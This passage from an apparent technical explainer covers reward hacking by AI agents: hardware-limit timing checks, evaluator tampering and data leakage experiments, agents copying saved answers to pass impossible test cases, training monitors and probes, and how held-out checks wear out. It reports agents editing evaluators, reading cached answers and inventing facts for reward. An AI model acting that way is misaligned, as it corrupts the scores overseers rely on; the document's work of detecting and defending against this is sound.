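| Returns a saved result | Copy the inputs and change their memory addresses before every run | 67 |

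In total, the checks flagged 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The true share of hacks could be higher, because the checks may have missed some. A language model also reads all the code before it runs, and a person reviews any program about to become the new baseline. Some defences also restrict legitimate programs. For example, the ban on extra streams rules out a valid way to run work in parallel.

Lin and colleagues add a check that doesn't depend on knowing the trick. For each task they calculate the shortest time that the hardware allows:

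T_min = max(calculations / calculation speed, data / memory bandwidth).

A processor that moves 8 terabytes a second needs at least 1 millisecond to move 8 gigabytes. If a program that is supposed to move that much data appears to finish in 0.2 milliseconds, someone should examine it. The time may still be correct, because the calculation uses only the size of the data and can miss legitimate shortcuts that depend on the contents, such as skipping zeros. A false time of 1.1 milliseconds would pass this check.

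Mechanical design has similar limits. If a strut with a cross-section of 50 square millimetres carries 10,000 newtons, its average stress is 200 megapascals. A simulation that reports a peak of 150 megapascals must be wrong.

Before releasing the benchmark, the team also ran its agent on every candidate task and removed those whose wording let the agent gain speed without writing a better program. An engineer could test a new design reward the same way before starting a long training run.

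*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) distinguishes two ways of corrupting an evaluation: evaluator tampering, where the agent changes the code that calculates or reports the score, and data leakage, where training uses the test data. An agent designing a bracket would be tampering if it edited the script that reads out the peak stress. There would be leakage if it could open the file of load cases reserved for the final test.

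They gave agents three machine-learning tasks (credit risk, image recognition and sentence sentiment) under four levels of protection. They first ran scripted attacks to find out what each level could stop, using 120 attacks per level for each of two language models.

| Protection | Tampering succeeds | Leakage succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| An untouched copy of the evaluator calculates the score | 0% | 100% |
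| Training can't open the test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped one kind of attack and had no effect on the other. The detectors raised no false alarms in control runs where the agent changed nothing.

The language models then worked without a script and were told only to improve the score. They tried to change the evaluator in about half of the episodes and never tried to read the test data. The untouched copy prevented any of the tampering from affecting the score, but lengthened the typical run by 25% to 31%.

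Atinafu and Cohen's tampering rate of 0.5 for both language models pools the results of two agents, so it might mean that one agent tampered every time and the other never did. They also count any edit to the evaluation file as an attempt, so some attempts may have been clumsy rather than exploitative. Still, where the agents could edit the evaluator, reported scores were often well above the true ones.

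Benchmarks for analog design now include both kinds of protection. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout*, the agent can write only in its own directory and can't see the reference solutions or the grading program. A run fails if any protected file has changed by the end. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) likewise uses an isolated verifier for its 50 tasks, on which agents work for two to six hours.

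### Tests that no honest agent can pass

A perfect score can be a sign that the agent cheated. One of Wahi's test sets had 47 contract cases, one of which mistakenly required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No sensible reading of the contract would produce that answer, yet some runs passed all 47 cases. The agents had found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. In a clean environment without file access, the same agent passed 68.1% of the cases.

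The same thing happened in six test sets, where the agents scored 100% with access to the saved answers and between 35.3% and 88.9% without it. Wahi now deliberately adds impossible cases, and a perfect score triggers an investigation before anyone uses the result.

For a design agent, an impossible case could be a specification that breaks a physical limit. The engineer could ask for a strut that carries 10,000 newtons with a cross-section of at most 50 square millimetres and a peak stress below 150 megapascals. If a design passes, the engineer can tell that either the evaluation has a fault or the agent has interfered with it, even without knowing how it passed.

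An impossible case catches only exploits that the agent uses on that case. An agent that cheats on only some tasks, or that recognises the impossible case, can go unnoticed. The case must never be used in training, because hacking is the only way to earn its reward and so the only behaviour that training on it could reinforce.

### Monitors during training

A monitor checks the agent's attempts during training and flags those that look like hacks. Impossible tasks are good for measuring how many hacks a monitor catches, because a pass on one is almost certainly a hack. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) uses them to collect 1,286 hacks from two sets of coding tasks. To make the monitors comparable, it sets each one to flag 2% of honest passes on the original tasks. One set of tasks had only 187 honest passes for setting this threshold, so 2% is fewer than four passes and the real false-alarm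 rate could be quite different.

It is harder to stop hacking by penalising whatever the monitor flags. Wong and colleagues tried this on the programming problems from their comparison of dense and sparse rewards. One monitor was a language model that read the answers, and the other was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model being trained. With either monitor, most runs still ended in hacking.

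The kind of error a monitor made mattered more than how many it made before training, since random errors have no pattern for the model to learn. Simulated monitors had access to the truth but gave wrong verdicts at random. Those that were right 70% or 90% of the time did as well as or better than real monitors with the same or higher accuracy.

With a 90% accurate monitor of this kind, hacking simply doesn't pay. A hack earns 3.5 points if the monitor misses it and 0.5 if the monitor catches it, for an average of

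0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

An honest attempt at the same problems earned about 1.25 on average, by the team's estimate.

Four language models did about equally well as judges in a test before training, but their performance differed during training. The trained model solved 19.4% of the test problems when GLM 5.1 was the judge, compared with 12.7% when Qwen3 235B was. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy as training went on.

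In three runs, the team also checked whether other judges could still recognise the hacks. Accuracy had fallen by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30% to 34% for three judges not used in training. These rough estimates suggest that a second language model is not automatically an independent check. A finer mesh or a physical test is more likely to have different errors.

Wong and colleagues improved monitoring by lowering the threshold for flagging, using easier problems and choosing a stronger judge. In a task of writing short biographies, where the hack was to invent facts, these changes cut hacking by 86 percentage points. With the probe, which they used to remove suspect answers from training instead of penalising them, similar changes cut hacking by only 9 points. In a medical chat task, both monitors reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. They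 still conclude that no method fully removed hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring can't replace a carefully designed reward.

### How a held-out check wears out

When a check finds a fault, the engineer should usually correct the reward. But the next agent then trains on a reward based partly on that check, so its result on the check is weaker evidence about faults that nobody has found.

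Suppose a training score has ten faults and a finer mesh can reveal six of them. The engineer checks the brackets on the finer mesh, fixes the faults it reveals and trains again until every bracket passes. Four faults remain, but the perfect pass rate doesn't show them. The finer mesh can still confirm that the six faults haven't returned, but finding the other four takes a different kind of test.

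The same thing happens when people tune a judge. Wahi adjusted the code-rating model's instructions on 15 code directories until its scores exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 directories, which included those 15, they matched 51.9% of the time.

To slow this down, Wahi sets some test cases aside at the start of each run and releases only their overall pass rate. On the largest test set, the optimiser could see 81 cases and 19 were held out. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the held-out ones, which suggests the improvement was real. Most of the other held-out sets had only four to eight cases, so a single case moves the pass rate by 12 to 25 points.

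Even an overall pass rate becomes less reliable if people use it to choose between versions. Suppose 20 versions would each pass 70% of all possible cases, and the engineer tests each on 19 cases. If their results vary independently, the highest-scoring version will pass nearly 90% on average, by luck alone.

The cleanest solution is to retire a check once it has influenced the reward and to judge the next version with a fresh one. When test cases are scarce, this makes each check weaker. If an engineer has 60 measured load cases and a bracket passes all of them, its failure rate is unlikely to be above about 5%. If the engineer instead seals the cases in three groups of 20, each of three versions can be judged on a fresh group, but a bracket that passes all 20 cases could still plausibly have a failure rate of up to about 14%.
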